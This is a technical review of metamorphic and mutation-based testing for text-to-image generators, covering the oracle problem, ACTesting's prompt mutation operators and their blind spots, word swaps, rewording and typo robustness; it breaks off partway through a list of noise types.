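# Metamorphic and mutation-based testing of text-to-image generators

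## Testing an image generator without an answer key

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion XL and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 turn a written description, called a prompt, into an image. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for checking programs whose correct output nobody can write down in advance. A tester applies it to an image generator by changing a prompt in a known way, generating an image from each version, and checking whether the two images relate as expected. If the new prompt adds a dog, the second image should contain a dog and everything the first prompt named.

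A generator takes two inputs, the prompt and a random seed, which is a number that fixes the noise from which the picture starts. The same prompt and seed will normally produce the same picture again, and changing only the seed produces a different one. Most people who use commercial generators can't see their internal workings, so a tester usually has only the prompts and pictures, and sometimes the seed.

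In *ACTesting*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2023) ran a tool of that name on five image generators and collected examples of a few recurring errors. Sometimes an object is missing. Given two wordings of a scene with a man, a bird and a stone, a generator drew all three for one wording but left out the man for the other. Sometimes an object is distorted. When the testers changed a prompt to seat a woman on a plate instead of a bench, her hand came out deformed. In other cases the relation between objects is wrong. One prompt put a grey cat on top of an umbrella, but the picture showed the cat under it.

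Gu and colleagues did not test counts, so their tool treats "dog" and "dogs" as the same. But generators also get counts wrong. In *Robustness Evaluation of Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks using Metamorphic Testing*, Park, Waseem and colleagues (2021) trained an older generator, StackGAN-v2, on bird photographs that each had exactly one extra bird. Some of the pictures it then generated had no extra bird, some had one and some had several.

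### The oracle problem

Somebody or something has to judge the picture before any of these can be called an error. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and they trace the term to William Howden in 1978. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a table of expected salaries that the tester compares with the program's output.

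No such answer key exists for pictures. One of Gu and colleagues' sample prompts is "A man is standing next to a motorcycle outside." The sentence leaves open how old the man is, what he wears, which side of the motorcycle he is on, what the weather is like and whether other people are around. A picture has to settle all of these details. Gu and colleagues similarly point out that a text can skip most relations between objects, while an image has to show them all. So a huge number of very different pictures are correct for this prompt, and a tester who compared the output with a reference photograph would reject nearly all of them.

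A person can look at a picture and see whether there is a man in it, but checking many pictures takes a long time. Gu and colleagues' experiments involved 142,170 images, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need almost 400 hours. Chen and Tse (2021) speak of an oracle problem both when no oracle exists and when the oracle takes too long to apply. For missing objects and wrong relations, image generators seem to pose mostly the second problem. Gu and colleagues put more weight on the subjectivity of judging images, which fits questions like "is this hand distorted?" better than "is there a motorcycle?"

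Automatic scores for image quality and for the match between image and text mostly measure similarity between features inside a neural network. Gu and colleagues object that such scores cannot identify which object went wrong.

### Relations in place of answers

Metamorphic testing gets around the missing answer key by comparing a program with itself. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain it with the sine function. What is the exact value of sin(12)? Hardly anyone knows offhand, so hardly anyone can say whether a program's answer is right. But for every x,

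sin(x) = sin(π − x)

and this is enough for a test. The tester runs the program on 12 and then on π − 12, which is about −8.8584. Suppose the program returns −0.5366 for 12 and +0.5366 for −8.8584, because a line of code drops the minus sign from negative inputs. The two results should be equal and they are not, so the program has a bug. The tester found it without ever learning the true value of sin(12). The test on its own does not reveal which of the two answers is the wrong one, only that at least one is.

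The identity is an example of a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general definition. For a program f and two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a metamorphic relation is an implication from a relation between the inputs, Rᵢ, to a relation between the outputs, Rₒ:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

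In the sine example, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The test reports a violation whenever Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. Testers start with x₁, the source input, and derive x₂, the follow-up input, from it. For image generators, these inputs are the source prompt and the follow-up prompt.

Even for sine, the two results may differ in the last digits because a computer rounds π, so a sensible tester allows a small tolerance. Similarly, the relation in ACTesting requires the distance between the contents of the two images to stay below a threshold ε.

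*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for a program to be correct, so a violation means the program has a fault. A pass is much weaker evidence that the program is correct. For example, a program that returns 0 for every x also satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x), as a Fortran programmer noted in *About "Metamorphic Testing" (property based tests)*.

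To describe this asymmetry, Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour and sound if everything it accepts is correct. The sine identity, with a suitable tolerance, is complete but unsound, since all correct programs pass, but so do some faulty ones. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses plainer terms for the two ways an oracle can mislead: a miss, when a faulty program passes, and a false alarm, when a correct program fails. The sine identity can lead only to misses, but both errors occur when testing image generators.

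### One test, from source prompt to verdict

The motorcycle prompt is again the source prompt, and the follow-up prompt is "A man and a dog are standing next to a motorcycle outside." The tester generates one image from each prompt and runs both images through an object detector, a model that lists the objects in an image and marks where they are.

Say the detector finds a person, a motorcycle and a car in the first image, and a motorcycle, a dog and a tree in the second. The obvious relation would be that the second image contains everything in the first, plus a dog. That is too strict. The car was the generator's own addition, no prompt mentioned it, and its absence from the second image is no error. So the tester keeps only the objects that the source prompt names. Write N for those objects, D₁ for what the detector found in the first image and D₂ for what it found in the second. The output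 relation is then

(D₁ ∩ N) ∪ {dog} ⊆ D₂

Here N is {person, motorcycle}, so D₂ must include a person, a motorcycle and a dog. D₂ has no person, which is a violation because adding a dog to the prompt made the man disappear. A fuller version of the test would also use a model that detects relations between objects to check that the man in the second picture is still next to the motorcycle.

Both kinds of mistake can occur in this example. The man may be in the second picture, half in shadow, and the detector may have overlooked him, which makes the reported error a false alarm. Or he may be missing because of an unlucky random seed rather than because of the dog. The generator did then make an error, but the tester has the wrong explanation for it.

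The test can just as easily miss an error that appears in both images. Suppose the generator had left the man out of both. D₁ ∩ N would then be {motorcycle}, the second image would only need to show a motorcycle and a dog, and the test would pass.

The remedy is to check each image against its own prompt as well. This is not strictly metamorphic testing, since it uses the prompt as a specification and needs only one image. The requirement that the dog appear is already partly a check of this kind. In practice, testers use both methods. Gu and colleagues report error rates from comparing pairs of images and, separately, the share of objects and relations in the prompts that their detection models failed to find in the images.

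### Demanding sameness and demanding a change

Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 papers. They usually describe the output relation in a single word, "equivalence" or, less often, "difference". For example, paraphrasing a question should leave the answer the same, while inserting a negation should change it.

Requiring only that the output be different is a weak test, because any new answer passes, including a wrong one. A relation can be stronger if it specifies how the output should change. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword should not increase the number of results. On Google, they got about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so the relation held. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives a similar example for medical images.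 After an independent region is attached to a scan, a program that looks for patterns should still find every pattern it found before.

Both kinds of test exist for image generators. *MetaLogic* (2025) pairs logically equivalent prompts, so the two pictures should show the same thing, while the test with the dog specifies a change. The most useful numbers on which kind gives more trustworthy verdicts come from the opposite task, image captioning, where a program writes a sentence about a picture.

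*Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) presents MetaIC, a tool that cuts an object out of one photograph, pastes it into another, and has a captioning program describe the second photograph before and after the change. The new caption should mention the same objects as the old one, plus the pasted object. It should also use singular and plural correctly, so a cow pasted into a picture without cows should appear as one cow. When a bird was pasted into a field of elephants, the caption described the elephants "with a person in a garment". Another caption described a single cow on a beach with dogs as two cows.

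The researchers ran MetaIC on six captioning systems, one of them a paid Microsoft service. Two of them checked every reported violation by hand and found that 16,825 contained a real captioning error. The systems omitted objects, misidentified them or gave the wrong quantity, much as image generators do. Between 84.9% and 98.4% of the reported violations were real, depending on the system and on how far the pasted object overlapped the others. Vocabulary caused most of the false alarms. For example, one system correctly described a pasted bird as a parrot, but "parrot" was not on MetaIC's list.

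For comparison, Yu and colleagues also ran a test that required the caption to stay the same after they blurred the photographs, sheared them, or changed their brightness or contrast, using transformations from a tool for testing image classifiers. Only 12.9% to 41.2% of the violations this test reported were real.

That is a big gap, but it does not mean that sameness relations don't work. Yu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not like for like, since the baseline was never meant for captions. A captioning program can describe a blurred photograph in new words and still be right, but a test that compares wording instead of content will count the new caption as an error. This matters even more for image generators, because two good pictures for equivalent prompts will almost never match pixel by pixel. The tester has to decide what must stay the same and find a way to measure it.

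False alarms also depend heavily on the domain. When Cho and colleagues ran 36 of their relations on three language models and examined 937 violations by hand, about 60% were real faults. They attributed most of the rest to the limits of metamorphic relations over natural language, rather than to anything specific to these models. Few transformations of text preserve its meaning in every case, which is a concern for testing image generators because their inputs are text.

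### Mutating inputs and mutating code

Testers often call a change to a prompt a mutation, and a fixed rule for making such changes a mutation operator. The term has an older use in classical mutation testing, where the tester plants small faults in copies of a program's code, runs an existing test suite on every copy, and counts how many of the faulty copies the suite catches. That count measures the quality of the test suite, whereas prompt mutation leaves the generator unchanged and evaluates the generator itself.

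*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the report that introduced the method, gives an example with elements of both metamorphic and mutation testing. It uses binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding half of the list and repeating. A mistake in one line of the program makes the search continue from two places past the middle entry instead of one, so it skips an entry. Classical mutation testers make this kind of edit on purpose.

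Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the faulty program correctly finds 25 in sixth place, so this test alone does not reveal the bug. Chen and colleagues then change the input and search for the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place. Both searches fail, which reveals the bug. In classical mutation testing, this result would count in favour of a test suite that includes those two searches.

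An image generator has hardly any code worth editing in this way, since its behaviour comes from numbers it learned in training. The nearest equivalent is to change the training data and retrain the generator, as in the earliest metamorphic study of a text-to-image model.

### From shortest paths to pictures

In their 1998 report, Chen and colleagues complained that testers wasted tests that found no error by making no further use of them. They proposed assuming that the program still had bugs and deriving new tests from the ones it had passed. They also considered the oracle problem. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On any sizeable network, nobody can easily confirm that a path is the shortest. But if the connections run both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the tester can swap the ends,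 run the program again and compare the two distances.

Segura and colleagues point out that people testing numerical programs had already made such comparisons using identities, and they credit the 1998 report with extending the idea to inequalities, subsets and any other relation. They counted 119 papers on the method by November 2015, in areas from web services to computer graphics.

Park and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to text-to-image generation in 2021. They pasted foreign objects into StackGAN-v2's training photographs of birds, retrained the model, and measured its output with the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier recognises each picture confidently and the pictures are varied. They started from the relation that a small, unobtrusive object in every training image should not drastically affect the score. Adding a bird lowered the score from 4.16 to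 3.50 and gave the generated pictures a grey tint, while adding a tree lowered it to 3.84. When they placed the added bird so that it never covered the main one, the tint disappeared and the score was 3.83. They suspected that the overlap had interfered with the step that locates the main bird in each photograph.

This is quite an appealing way to investigate a fault, but it is shaky as metamorphic testing. Park and colleagues don't quantify "drastically", so it is unclear what would count as a violation. Some of the later relations, which they derived from earlier results, predict that the grey tint will appear. A correct generator doesn't have to produce a grey tint, so these relations are hypotheses about a fault, not necessary conditions of correct behaviour. The Inception Score also doesn't take the prompt into account, so a generator could score well even if the text had no effect on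 its images. Each of the eight test cases required a new model and about 33 hours of training. Park and colleagues left changes to the text for future work.

Those changes came with ACTesting in December 2023. Gu and colleagues call it the first testing method designed specifically for text-to-image software. Given the StackGAN-v2 study, that is slightly generous, but the claim holds if it means tests that alter the prompt of a finished generator. Captioning research had continued, with *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) appearing a month earlier, and ACTesting draws more on that research than on the work of Park and colleagues. It replaces, removes or adds objects in a prompt, then compares the sets of objects and relations in the images generated before and after the change. Gu and colleagues cite the MetaIC paper as the model for these metamorphic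 relations.

Image generators are harder to check than captioning systems. The captioning systems that MetaIC tested return a sentence, and standard language software can pick out the nouns. ACTesting has to find the objects in a picture, so it relies on neural networks that make errors of their own. The generator can also draw the same prompt differently every time.

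## Replacing, removing and adding objects in a prompt

The source prompts for ACTesting are 4,062 captions that Gu and colleagues took from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of photographs captioned by people. The tool reduces each caption to a list of entity-relation triples, each consisting of two objects and the relation between them. It then changes the list and writes a new sentence from the result.

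### From caption to triples and back

One of their captions is "Two dogs and a cat sleeping on their human's bed." A language-processing toolkit called Stanza parses the sentence, and ACTesting turns it into three triples:

(dog, with, cat), (dog, on, bed), (cat, on, bed)

The tool also replaces each word with a broader class, using 150 classes of object and 50 of relation. "Man" becomes "person", "sleep on" becomes "on", and "and" becomes "with". It needs these classes to compare a sentence with a picture, because the models that examine the picture can only assign labels from a fixed list. The triples lose detail as a result, and no longer record that there are two dogs, that the animals are asleep or that the bed belongs to a human.

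After changing the triples, ACTesting turns them back into a sentence. *Automated Testing Method for Text-to-Image Software* (Gu, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes using templates for the sentence structure and then BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, to fill in details. The generator draws one image from the source prompt and one from the follow-up prompt. An object detector lists the objects in each image, and a second model builds a scene graph, which adds the relations between those objects. ACTesting then compares the two images and reports object errors and relation errors separately.

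Gu and colleagues chose this route because the usual ways of disturbing a text, such as swapping words or adding spelling mistakes, can damage its meaning. But rebuilding the sentence causes a milder version of the same problem. A person wrote the caption used for the source image, while a template and BERT produced the sentence used for the follow-up image, so the two prompts differ by both the mutation and whatever the rebuilding changed. A sentence rebuilt from the unchanged triples would be a good control, but none of the seven sets of prompts that Gu and colleagues used (the originals, a baseline with synonyms, one set for each of the three operators and two for combinations) provides it.

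### Three operators and their relations

In ACTesting, a tool by Gu and colleagues, the entity changing operator replaces one object with another. Triple removal deletes a triple and is applied only to captions with more than one. Triple augmentation adds an object and its relation, which the tool picks from candidates it collected from the dataset.

Write D₁ and D₂ for the classes of object in the source and follow-up images, and L₁ and L₂ for the relation words, such as "on". Gu and colleagues define all their metamorphic relations through the overlap D₁ ∩ D₂. After a removal, the overlap must equal D₂, which is the same as requiring that everything in the follow-up image also be in the source image. After an augmentation, it must equal D₁, so everything in the source image must persist. When object a becomes object b, the overlap must equal both D₁ without a and D₂ without b. In plain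 set notation, where the backslash means "without", the requirements are:

| Operator | Objects | Relation words |
|---|---|---|
| Entity changing (a becomes b) | D₁ \ {a} = D₂ \ {b} | L₁ = L₂ |
| Triple removal | D₂ ⊆ D₁ | L₂ ⊆ L₁ |
| Triple augmentation | D₁ ⊆ D₂ | L₁ ⊆ L₂ |

The general relation in ACTesting has a tolerance ε, but these specific relations have none, so a single object in the wrong set is a violation.

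The caption "A man is watching a bird standing on a stone" yields the triples (person, watching, bird) and (bird, on, stone). A correct source image gives D₁ = {person, bird, stone} and L₁ = {watching, on}.

**Entity changing.** Replacing the stone with a bench gives "A man is watching a bird standing on a bench." If the follow-up image shows a person, a bird and a bench, the test passes, because both sets contain a person and a bird once the tester leaves out the stone and the bench. If it shows only a bird on a bench, the person is missing from the follow-up set, which is a violation. If all three appear but the bird is under the bench, the object comparison passes and the relation-word comparison fails.

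**Triple augmentation** adds a triple such as (person, with, dog) to the prompt, giving "A man with a dog is watching a bird standing on a stone." An image with a person, a dog, a bird and a stone passes, but one in which the dog sits on the stone and the bird has disappeared is a violation.

**Triple removal.** Deleting (bird, on, stone) leaves "A man is watching a bird." A follow-up image of a person and a bird passes. The relation is violated only if the follow-up image contains something that the source image lacks. Suppose the generator left the man out of the source image, so that D₁ = {bird, stone}, but drew him for the shorter, easier prompt. Then D₂ = {person, bird} is not a subset of D₁, and the violation reveals the error in the source image.

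Removal and augmentation are therefore the same test run in opposite directions. Both require that whatever the generator draws for the shorter prompt also appear in its picture for the longer one. Removing a triple doesn't always remove an object. In the caption about the dogs and the cat, every object belongs to two triples, so removing any one triple leaves all three objects in the prompt.

### What the relations miss

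Like the motorcycle test, all three relations miss the error if the generator leaves the man out of both images. In the replacement test, for example, the two images would show {bird, stone} and {bird, bench}, and the test would pass.

Suppose the generator leaves the man out of any given picture with probability p, independently each time, and makes no other errors. Augmentation reveals this only if the man is in the first image and missing from the second, which has probability p(1 − p). Removal reveals it only in the reverse case, which has the same probability. Entity changing catches both cases, so its probability is 2p(1 − p). These probabilities are 9% and 18% for both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so a generator that rarely draws the man gets the same violation rate as one that usually does. The rate is highest for a generator that omits him half the time.

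So a tester can't safely rank generators by violation rate alone, and a generator's most consistent weaknesses are among the hardest to find this way. Gu and colleagues also separately count the prompted objects missing from each image. That count doesn't have this problem, because it rises steadily with p.

The relations also don't require the new object to appear. If the dog is missing after the augmentation, D₁ ⊆ D₂ still holds. The replacement test likewise passes without the bench, because removing it from D₂ changes nothing. The caption relation in MetaIC, by Yu and colleagues, is stricter because it requires the inserted object to appear.

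This is puzzling because Gu and colleagues report that missing objects are the most common kind of error and often occur after entity changing. In one of their examples, "surfboard" replaced "child" and the image had no surfboard. They count such omissions as object errors, yet an image that lacks only the surfboard satisfies their relation. Their software presumably checks more than the published relation.

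Removal has a different weakness, which is that a blank follow-up image passes because the empty set is a subset of every set. An image that still contains the stone also passes, but that is probably right. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* describes an extra rule for this case in the captioning tool ROME, which erases objects from photographs. If ROME erases every object of a class, the new caption must not mention that class. The rule makes sense for captions because the object is no longer in the photograph. It doesn't apply to image generators, because a prompt that doesn't mention a stone still allows one.

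For the same reason, the removal relation can be too strict. If the generator now puts the bird on a branch, the tree causes a violation, just as the missing car would have in the motorcycle test if that test weren't restricted to named objects. Gu and colleagues often refer to "focal" objects, so they may apply the same restriction, but their formulas don't include it. They attribute most of their false alarms to the detector mistaking background for a focal object.

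In the check on relation words, L₁ and L₂ can only contain words like "on" and "watching", not whole triples. Replacing the stone with a bench turns (bird, on, stone) into (bird, on, bench), so sets of whole triples would differ even for two correct images. The check therefore gives the same result for a man watching a bird and a bird watching a man. Because a set lists each word once, it also gives the same result whether "on" is used correctly once or twice.

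A tester could close most of these gaps by checking that every object named in the follow-up prompt appears in its image, as in the motorcycle test, and by comparing whole triples after renaming the replaced object. Object counts would still need a separate check because the triples don't record numbers.

That omission matters more now. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial generators on the 48 hardest prompts from a larger dataset. Ideogram 3.0 still left out requested elements, the kind of error ACTesting looks for, but the two best systems lost points mainly for miscounted objects and distorted geometry.

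### Does adaptability density choose the mutations?

Gu and colleagues present their operators as guided by "adaptability density", their term for a generator's capacity to handle varied inputs and still work properly. They start with the generator's average performance over a set M of possible prompts:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every prompt μ in M

Here π is the generator, R(π, μ) is a measure of how well it does on prompt μ, E takes the average over repeated runs, and p(μ) is the weight of that prompt. No tester can run every prompt in M, and Gu and colleagues argue that drawing prompts at random in proportion to p is inefficient. They want a more purposeful choice, so they introduce a function d that gives each prompt a density. Ideally, it satisfies

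Φ(π, μ₁, p) > Φ(π, μ₂, p) if d(μ₁) < d(μ₂)

This formula contradicts the paper's explanation of it. According to the formula, a generator does better on prompts with a lower density, but in the explanation a higher density corresponds to better performance. In the paper's example, the image that shows every requested object also has the higher density.

The formula would make sense if d stood for difficulty, as it does in almost the same formula in *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), which discusses "difficulty-driven sampling". The tester first estimates how hard each problem is, for example from its complexity or from the results of a group of systems, and then concentrates on the range of difficulty where the results will be most informative, since problems that are too easy or too hard for a system reveal little about it.

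ACTesting has no such estimate. Gu and colleagues consider adaptability density too difficult to calculate directly, so they tie it to how well the objects and relations in the image match those in the prompt. A tester learns this only after generating the image. A tool could still use the results of one round to guide choices in the next, but ACTesting doesn't. Gu and colleagues report no density for any prompt. Their removal operator picks a triple at random and their augmentation operator picks a candidate at random. For entity changing, they give no rule for choosing either the old object or the new one.

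Anyone searching for hard prompts would also have little reason to remove a triple, since removal makes the remaining content somewhat easier for the generator to handle, as Gu remarks in the earlier version of the paper. Removal is useful for exposing errors in the source image, but for reasons unrelated to density.

So the constraint doesn't seem to guide the choice of any particular mutation. At most, it motivates changing objects and relations and leaving the other words alone. That is sensible, since a missing object is easier to check for than a missing mood, but it doesn't require the formulas. The experiments also can't show that density helps, because their baseline replaces random words with synonyms and so differs from the three operators in both what it changes and how it chooses. A fair test would use the same operators twice, once with random choices and once with choices based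 on a measured density.

### Swapping one word for a similar one

Structured Semantic Alignment, published in the same month as ACTesting's first version, uses a more careful choice of replacement. In *Uncovering Limitations in Text-to-Image Generation*, Feng, Sui and Zhang (2023) parse a prompt and replace one word with another of the same part of speech. The new word may have nearly the same meaning or a different one. For example, the dog in "A man sits near a dog" becomes a puppy, a sheep or a traffic light.

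Feng and colleagues considered choosing replacements by word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Used alone, this method produces strange sentences. "Fork" and "plate" are close, for example, but replacing "fork" with "plate" in "He uses the fork to eat" makes no sense. They concluded that the new word also has to fit its context. Their own examples don't always meet this standard, as one replaces the woman in "Woman in a red and blue jacket" with a cow.

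The principle behind the method is metamorphic: similar prompts should give similar images, and different prompts should give different ones. The scoring is not, because it compares each image with its own prompt. The method builds a tree from the sentence and a scene graph from the image, and represents both as vectors. The score is

d(u, v) + (1/k) · Σ d(uᵢ, eᵢ), summed over k pairs

where d is a measure of similarity, u and v represent the whole text and the whole image, and each uᵢ and eᵢ represent a matching part of the text and the image. An object missing from both images lowers both scores, so this approach avoids the shared-omission problem. In exchange, the tester gets a number instead of a verdict on each object.

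Feng and colleagues took 250 MS-COCO captions and made five mutations of each, for 1,500 prompts in total including the originals. They tested six generators, from StackGAN to Stable Diffusion, all of which are now old. For four of them they reported how the score fell as they changed a larger share of the words:

| Generator | Original prompts | 13% of words changed | 29% changed | 54% changed |
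|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E mini | 62.5 | 58.6 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| DALL-E mega | 65.8 | 62.2 | 54.0 | 50.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 72.1 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Composable Diffusion | 76.6 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 64.7 |

Scores also depended on which kind of word changed. Stable Diffusion scored 67.2 when the subject of the sentence changed, 64.1 when the object changed and 59.4 when the relation changed. The order was the same for the other three generators, although Composable Diffusion's scores for the object and the relation were nearly equal, at 64.5 and 64.2.

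The errors Feng and colleagues found resemble those that Gu and colleagues collected. A hair drier was missing from a scene with a sheep, and a bicycle appeared under a boat instead of on top of it. Feng and colleagues also found errors caused by ambiguous words. When asked for an orange near a car, Stable Diffusion drew an orange car.

There are two reasons to be careful with the scores. First, Feng and colleagues give the same four numbers for the original prompts in one place and for mutated prompts in another, so at least one label must be wrong. Second, a falling score may not mean that the images got worse. The scoring method relies on models trained on particular data, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well for words or images outside that data. Changing half the words in a caption can easily produce such cases. Scoring real photographs that match the mutated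 captions would show how much of the fall comes from the scoring, but their results include no such comparison.

### Is failing on an odd scene a defect?

Random replacement often produces scenes that hardly anyone photographs. Besides the surfboard in place of a child, Gu and colleagues describe a prompt in which "guy" replaced "rock", and the generator left out the guy. These results may reflect defects in the generator or unreasonable requests by the tester.

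Researchers who test neural networks judge whether an input is valid in two ways, which give different answers for the surfboard. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input invalid if nobody can recognise it as part of the program's input domain. Other researchers call an input invalid if it is under-represented in the training data, according to *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025). Automated checks accepted 84% of the artificial inputs in Riccio and Tonella's study, although some of the changes also altered the correct answer.

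Developers waste time on invalid tests because they have to sort through them by hand. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) used a model of the training data to judge validity, and found that an average of 42% of the tests from earlier tools were invalid.

Rarity in the training data is a poor reason to call an image generator's prompt invalid. People use image generators partly to get pictures that nobody has taken, and a rare scene can still have an obvious correct answer. Rejecting rare prompts would probably rule out the surfboard prompt, so the missing surfboard would not count as a defect. Rarity is a reasonable standard for a program that reads handwritten digits, because an unrecognisable smudge has no correct answer.

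The paper on image-level reduction makes a similar complaint about captioning tests, criticising MetaIC for pasting a tiny sofa into a picture of fruit on a table. The problem there is that the input itself looks fake, whereas a prompt about a surfboard on a rock is a normal English sentence describing an unusual scene.

Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, take the same view of video generators, treating "a rainbow at night" and "a snowy beach" as valid requests and the failure to generate them as a fault in the model. They argue that as the model turns noise into a video, it drifts towards what was most common in its training data, such as a rainbow in daylight. To check this, they removed the rare element from each prompt and generated videos from the rest. The results closely matched the videos from the full prompts, as if the rare element had had no effect.

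Generators can draw most scenes of this kind, which is another reason to count failures as defects. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, each matched with a common pair. A vision-language judge, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, checked whether both concepts were present and correctly related. Ten open models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones.

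More radical changes to reality lower scores further. Lei and colleagues also wrote prompts that break a law of nature and describe the visible result outright. With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, the best model, Nano Banana Pro, scored 0.76 on these and 0.93 on ordinary scenes.

Some replacements produce prompts that don't describe a clear scene. If ACTesting replaced the man in the earlier caption, the prompt could become "A bench is watching a bird standing on a stone." People would disagree about whether the bench should have eyes or just face the bird, so there is no agreed picture to compare the output with, and the relation check would probably report a violation whatever the generator drew. Gu and colleagues describe no filter for such prompts. A simple one would be to ask a few people to sketch the scene, and to drop the prompt if they couldn't or if their sketches showed different things.

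The remaining odd prompts are fair tests, but a tester should report them separately from the ordinary ones. A generator that omits a man when a dog is added to the prompt will disappoint far more users than one that can't replace a child with a surfboard, and a single error rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. Matched pairs of common and rare prompts, like those Lei and colleagues used, are a good way to separate them. If a generator draws the common version correctly but fails on the rare one, the unusual combination is the likely cause. Failing on both suggests a more general weakness.

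## Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning

Rewording a prompt avoids introducing odd scenes, because the new prompt describes the same scene as the original. If "a cat and a dog" is a reasonable request, so is "a dog and a cat", and the two pictures should have the same content.

Two prompts have the same meaning for a tester if exactly the same pictures are correct for both. In a valid test, the rewording must therefore keep the same set of correct pictures, and the comparison must cover only what all of those pictures share, which here is a cat and a dog.

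### Synonyms, paraphrases and word order

Replacing a word with a synonym is a standard relation in language testing. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels a text's sentiment, which should keep its label after such a replacement. Pictures depend on finer distinctions than sentiment does. One of the swaps Feng and colleagues used replaces "dog" with "puppy", which will rarely turn a good review into a bad one but does make a picture of an adult dog wrong. Ambiguous words cause a similar problem. Changing "a mouse on a desk" to "a rodent on a desk" rules out the computer mouse.

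Paraphrasing a whole sentence gives more room for such slips, but the objects in the pictures seem to stay fairly stable. *ContextBias* (2026) measured how much four generators' pictures of people in different roles varied when the prompts changed. For 95.0% of the combinations of role and object label, the differences between prompts were not statistically significant. The figure was 92.1% for labels describing people and only 64.9% for labels describing the camera. Some of the prompts also changed the location or activity, so the study didn't test paraphrasing alone, and a difference can be real without being statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that paraphrase tests should compare objects and ignore differences in the camera labels.

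A good translation also rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. *UniGenBench++* (2025) gives each of its prompts in English and Chinese, and in a short and a long form. The short and long forms are better treated as different requests, because a longer prompt usually adds requirements.

Changing the word order preserves the meaning of "a cat and a dog" but not of "a boy is chasing a girl", where swapping the nouns also swaps the roles. It can also change which nouns an adjective describes. In "a black cat and dog" the dog is probably black, while in "a dog and black cat" it can be any colour.

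Even a safe swap changes the picture. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, gave nine generators prompts such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", which leave the layout open. They counted how often the first-named subject appeared on the left (N_L) and on the right (N_R), and calculated

100 · |N_L − N_R| / (N_L + N_R)

A model scores 0 if its pictures are split evenly between the two layouts and 100 if they all have the same layout. Scores ranged from 52.6 for Stable Diffusion XL to 91.6 for Qwen-Image, which means that about 96% of Qwen-Image's pictures had the same layout. GPT-Image scored 86.4 and Nano Banana 81.0. The skew probably comes from the training data, since the first-named subject was on the left in 89.2% of the 23,020 captioned web pictures that Zhang and colleagues checked.

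If swapping the nouns in a prompt changes where the subjects stand in the image, that isn't an error, because the prompt doesn't specify their positions. A tester who compared positions would report a false violation nearly every time the nouns were swapped.

The habit of placing the first-named object on the left causes errors when the scene has a fixed layout. On a clock face, the 9 belongs on the left whichever number the prompt mentions first. Zhang and colleagues built 400 such tests, each with two versions of the prompt that differed only in order. The generators placed the objects correctly in 79.5% to 93.6% of the usable pictures when the prompt named the left-hand object first, and in 14.1% to 28.2% when it named the right-hand object first. Zhang and colleagues picked these scenes because order and layout can conflict in them, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary prompts. But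 the effect is large enough to make reordering one of the more productive operators when the correct layout is known.

### Typos, emojis and other noise

A spelling error preserves the meaning if a reader can still tell which word the writer intended. *ProTIP* (2024) tested generators with random changes to characters, such as "daog" for "dog", which is still recognizable. But changing one letter of "goat" can produce "boat", which changes the prompt's meaning.

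Sometimes a prompt deliberately asks for a misspelling, such as a particular mistake on a shop sign. *Imag-Eval* (2026) found that, at most difficulty levels, the text in the pictures deviated much more from the requested text when the requested text contained typos. In 30% of the inspected failures, the picture contained different spelling mistakes from the ones the prompt specified. This test would also detect a generator that silently corrects typos, which an ordinary spelling test would miss.

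Random typos are also much milder than deliberately chosen ones. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) searched for small character edits that moved a prompt as far as possible from the original in the text encoder, which turns words into numbers. With even one edit, Stable Diffusion XL's pictures matched the original caption less well than pictures from a version with a hardened encoder. This measures the worst case, which matters for security but is a poor guide to the effects of careless typing.

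*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested a wider range of noise on eight generators. It lists 14 types of change in eight categories:

- spelling mistakes
- emojis
- hashtags and mentions
- capital letters with spaces between them
- words or phrases in another language
- irrelevant text
- broken grammar
- obscure vocabulary

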